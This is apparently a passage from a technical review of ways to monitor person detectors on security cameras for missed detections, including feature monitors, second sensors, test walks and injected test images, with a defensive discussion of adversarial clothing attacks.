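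On familiar photographs, the miss rate in accepted images fell from 36% to about 16%, so the system still missed roughly one person in six without a warning. In bad weather, the miss rate fell only from 34% to 29%.

The paper's conclusion gives 85% recall for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results show an average recall of 34.2% for the new kinds. These include cartoons, sketches and tattoos, which matter little for security, but no set of night images.

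### How much the monitor rejects

A monitor can improve recall among the images it accepts by rejecting many images. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of safe images. They do not report what share of all images it rejected, but the recall figures give a minimum for the share of all people who appeared in rejected images.

Let *A* be the share of all people who appear in accepted images. The detector found 84.5% of them, and this cannot be more than the 64.3% of people it found in total. So

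0.845 × *A* ≤ 0.643

and *A* is at most 76%. The rejected familiar photographs therefore contained at least 24% of all people. This minimum assumes that the detector found nobody in any rejected image. If it found 40% of the people there, the rejected images contained about 45% of all people. An operator would have to check those images in some other way.

The 5% figure may not hold in bad weather or at night either, because Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold using familiar photographs and applied it unchanged to the other images.

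The familiar test photographs were also more crowded than a quiet yard, with an average of four people each. An image counted as unsafe if the detector missed any of them, which is more likely in a crowd, so the monitor may partly have learned to reject crowded images. That would not help when the detector misses a single intruder. Zimmermann and colleagues also appear to have used only photographs with people in them, so the test does not show whether the monitor can tell an empty yard from one with a missed person.

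The comparison with novelty detectors was also uneven, because the detectors learned only from safe images. A classifier trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features raised recall among accepted images to 69.1%, and one using both models' features without the similarity measure raised it to 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining two models and training on known misses.

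A security site would need such examples from its own night pictures. Recordings of staged crossings could supply some, but probably far fewer than the tens of thousands of photographs in this experiment.

The monitor has to run DINO as well as YOLOv8, which takes extra computing time. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure this delay, but suggest checking only every few frames of a video.

### Monitors that use only the detector's own features

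Earlier monitors worked without a second model. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) used a detector's internal features to predict when its accuracy on an image would fall below a critical level. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) shows why internal features might help where confidence scores do not. In its examples of failure, mAP was below 0.4 although the detector's confidence was above 0.5.

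Dario and colleagues tested a monitor that compares the detector's features for each predicted box with those of correct boxes from training. On ordinary runway images, 38% of the images it rejected contained an error, so it was much more selective than the image-quality check. But with heavy noise, the detector made an error in 82% of images, and the monitor caught only about one in 17 of these. Many of the errors were probably missing boxes, which neither this monitor nor a calibration measure can detect, because both use only the boxes the detector predicts.

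A monitor that uses features from the whole image does not have this gap. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested one on a vehicle detector that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They calculated simple statistics, such as the mean, spread and maximum, for each part of the detector's network that they monitored. A separate small network then processed these statistics over four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds.

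The detector missed at least one object in the area ahead of the car in 15% of 6,019 test frames. The monitor can catch more of these frames if it also flags more sound ones:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Sound frames that it flags | Flagged frames that contain a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor had to flag almost four in five frames. At that setting, a flagged frame was only slightly more likely to contain a miss than a frame chosen at random. They describe the monitor as a supporting signal rather than a standalone alarm.

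The detector's highest confidence score was also tested as a warning of a miss, and it did worse than chance. This is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and the detector usually gives at least one of them a high score.

Examining several frames instead of one raised the area under the ROC curve only from 0.686 to 0.704. The monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones. This could provide a useful early warning, but many misses last longer than half a second, so the monitor may only have been detecting misses already under way. Comparing frames adds little delay, taking 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

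### Checking for inconsistent output

Some misses can be spotted in the detector's output. If a detector finds a person in one frame, nobody in the next, and the person again in the frame after that, it has probably made a mistake. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such observations into short programs that check the output. Across several uses, including video analytics, 88% to 100% of the errors the checks flagged were real. The checks also caught errors the model had made with high confidence.

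*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) tested a similar check for objects that suddenly disappear. When the researchers introduced 112 such disappearances into correct labels, the check detected 109 and gave 10 false warnings. On a real detector's output, 84% to 93% of the check's warnings were correct in four test scenarios.

These figures are far better than those for the monitors that examine features, but the problem is easier. The check can flag a missed person only if the detector found that person in other frames. If the detector misses someone all the way across the yard, the frames are consistent with one another and the check flags nothing.

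Harmless changes can also trigger checks on the number of detections. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating, and what can we do* (2022), researchers pointed a camera at a still scene and bypassed video compression. Removing flickering light reduced the largest variation on one measure from 13.0% to 8.7%, but the number of detected objects still fluctuated noticeably. A site should measure the normal variation at night before it treats a small change as a warning.

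### A second sensor

A second sensor can reveal a person the detector missed in every frame. If a thermal camera detects somebody by the fence and the ordinary camera detects nobody there, at least one of them is wrong. Kang and colleagues wrote a check of this kind for self-driving cars. It counts the objects found by LiDAR that don't overlap any bounding box from the camera.

Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, provide the figures needed to judge this kind of check in the dark. They compared an ordinary video camera with an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. They recorded from a car with both cameras behind the windscreen, used a beam splitter to give them the same view, and trained detectors for both on the same recordings.

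The low-light test frames, in which at least 95% of the pixels were nearly black, contained 37,790 labelled objects, including cars and people:

| | Event camera found it | Event camera missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera found it | 21,086 | 542 |
| Ordinary camera missed it | 6,669 | 9,493 |

These counts agree with the overall recall that Feng and Zhou report, 73% for the event camera and 57% for the ordinary one. The event camera found 6,669 of the 16,162 objects that the ordinary camera missed, so comparing the two could have exposed 41% of the misses. The event camera's advantage was larger for people. In low light, it found 69% of them and the ordinary camera found 38%. For people whose boxes covered fewer than 1,024 pixels, the figures were 30% and 3%.

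The two sensors may also disagree because the second one is wrong. Only 22% of the event detector's boxes with a confidence score above 0.1 were correct, compared with 78% for the ordinary camera. Feng and Zhou used a stricter threshold of 0.3 for the counts in the table, which would remove some of the false boxes, but a site would still have to measure how often the second sensor's warnings were false.

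The results may not carry over to a fixed camera. An event camera on a moving car receives a signal even from stationary objects because the whole view moves, but on a fixed mount it would receive almost no signal from a person standing still. The beam splitter also halved the light reaching each camera, which put the ordinary camera at a one-stop disadvantage.

In the dark, event cameras record fewer real changes and relatively more noise. Feng and Zhou simulated this in a daytime recording by keeping 30% of the events and adding random ones. The share of objects found fell from 88% to 2%.

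### Estimating what both sensors missed

A site without labelled images can count the first three numbers in the table but not the fourth. Two-sample counting, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, estimates the fourth number from the other three.

Let *b* be the number of objects found by both sensors, *e* the number found only by the event camera, *v* the number found only by ordinary video, and *x* the number missed by both. If the sensors miss objects independently, ordinary video finds the same share of the objects that the event camera found as of those it missed:

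*b* / (*b* + *e*) = *v* / (*v* + *x*)

It follows that

*x* = *e* × *v* / *b* = 6,669 × 542 / 21,086 ≈ 171

The true number was 9,493, about 55 times as many. An operator using the method would also be far too confident in the event camera. It found 97% of the objects that ordinary video found, which looks like excellent recall, but only 73% of all the objects.

The estimate fails because the same objects are difficult for both sensors. In Feng and Zhou's analysis, an object's size in the image had the strongest effect on whether either detector found it. Suppose each sensor finds 90% of 50 nearby people and 10% of 50 distant people, and the sensors miss people independently within each group. On average, both sensors find 41 people, each finds 9 that the other misses, and both miss 41. The formula estimates the number both miss as 9 × 9 / 41, or about 2.

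The estimate is just as misleading for people alone. From Feng and Zhou's rounded percentages, the formula predicts that both sensors missed about 130 people in low light, but the annotated number was about 2,150. The annotated counts may also be too low, because in poor light the annotators drew the boxes on images reconstructed from the event camera's data and may have overlooked objects that this camera did not record clearly.

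When two sensors tend to miss the same objects, the estimate should be treated as a minimum. Counting near and far people separately would improve it, provided another source supplies the distance of people one sensor missed. It would be better to choose a second sensor that fails for different reasons. A vibration sensor on the fence, for example, does not depend on light or on a person's size in the picture, although rain or wind could still affect both it and the camera.

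### Test walks

Live checks test the system with a person who is known to be present. They are the only monitors described here that compare the detector's output with the correct answer. The simplest is a scheduled test walk, in which a guard crosses the scene at a set time to see whether an alarm follows.

None of the studies described here tested how well such walks work as a monitor, but a calculation can estimate how often they would cause false warnings. Suppose a healthy system detects 95% of walks, and a guard makes one walk each night. If every failed walk caused a warning, the site would receive about 18 false warnings a year. If a warning required two failures in a row, the site would receive a false one about every 420 nights.

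The drawback is a longer delay. A detector that finds nobody would trigger a warning after two nights. One that still finds half of all people would trigger it after six nights on average, and several intruders could cross in that time. More walks each night would shorten the delay, as long as they differ enough to count as separate tests. They should also cover the far end of the yard, because detecting an easy walk past the gate is weak evidence that the system can detect distant figures.

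### Inserted test images

Software can run many more tests than a guard can, by adding a recorded person to a copy of the live picture and checking whether the detector returns a box. Astronomers call this an injection–recovery test. *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video* (2026) describes one in an unrelated field, which tested whether video compression had caused six bright objects to flicker. The researchers added six dots of constant brightness to the video, along with noise like that in the original, then compressed it with the same settings and measured the dots the same way as the objects.

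An image of a person inserted into security camera video also needs to match the brightness, blur and noise of the current picture, or the test will be too easy. If the detector receives compressed video, the software should add the person before compression.

An inserted image tests only the steps after the point of insertion, so it can reveal that an update has damaged the detector or that the threshold is wrong. It cannot show whether a real person would produce a usable signal on the sensor, because the software decides how bright the inserted person looks. If a lamp fails and the software keeps adding a well-lit figure, the detector may pass every test while missing everyone in the yard, a fault that a test walk would expose.

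### An unexpected drop in false alarms

Routine false alarms can also serve as a check, because a detector that has stopped working may no longer react to foxes or headlights. As an illustration, suppose a camera normally produces five false alarms a night, at random and independent times. The chance of a night with none is

e<sup>−5</sup> ≈ 0.7%

A night without alarms would then be a good reason to inspect the camera. This rule would cause two or three false warnings a year with one camera, and about one every three nights with 50. If a camera normally produces only one false alarm a night, it would produce none on 37% of nights, so a quiet night would be little reason to inspect it.

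False alarms often cluster, for instance on windy nights or when insects are active, so quiet nights are more common than this calculation suggests. Comparing nights with similar weather would help. A sudden stop in false alarms suggests a fault, but a normal number of them does not show that the detector can still find people.

### An attacker who affects the same camera

Most of these monitors rely on the same camera as the detector, so an attacker who changes what the camera records may affect both. Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks as errors on familiar-looking images, which image-quality checks are not designed to catch. The table covers an intruder in altered clothing. Its delays are estimates for a typical set-up, and nobody has tested these monitors against the clothing attacks described earlier.

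| Monitor | Shortest delay | Likely response to altered clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Light meter or image-quality check | Less than a second to a few seconds | No warning if the rest of the picture looks normal |
| Comparison of two models' features | The time to run both models | Unknown, and an attacker could try to fool both models |
| Check for inconsistent output | A few frames | A warning only if the attack fails in some frames |
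| Second sensor | A few seconds | A warning if the second sensor still detects the person |
| Test walk | Until the next walk, often a day | No warning if the guard wears ordinary clothes |
| Inserted test image | Minutes | No warning if the inserted person wears ordinary clothes |
| Drop in false alarms | A night or more | No warning |

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that changes designed to fool both YOLOv8 and DINO could evade their monitor. Fooling both is probably harder than fooling the detector alone, but both models receive the same picture, and anyone can download them to practice attacks on them.

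A second sensor is the most promising defence because it can observe the intruder in a different way. Another camera gives less protection, since the attack by Kim and colleagues worked on visible and thermal images together. A fence sensor or radar would force the attacker to find a different method. The second sensor should also have its own power supply and connection, so that one cut cable does not disable both.

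An attacker may interfere with the camera only briefly, for example by shining a lamp into the lens. An image-quality check could detect this within seconds, but a test walk later that night would not. Test walks at random times are harder to avoid than walks at a fixed hour, although an attack lasting only a minute will usually fall between two of them.

Using several monitors catches some errors that a single monitor would miss, but it also produces more false warnings. Dario and colleagues combined their image-quality check and their feature monitor with a third check, which compared the aircraft's position with the normal approach to the runway. Together, the three caught 48% of the images with errors, about twice as many as any one of them alone. They also rejected 39% of the images that the detector had processed correctly.
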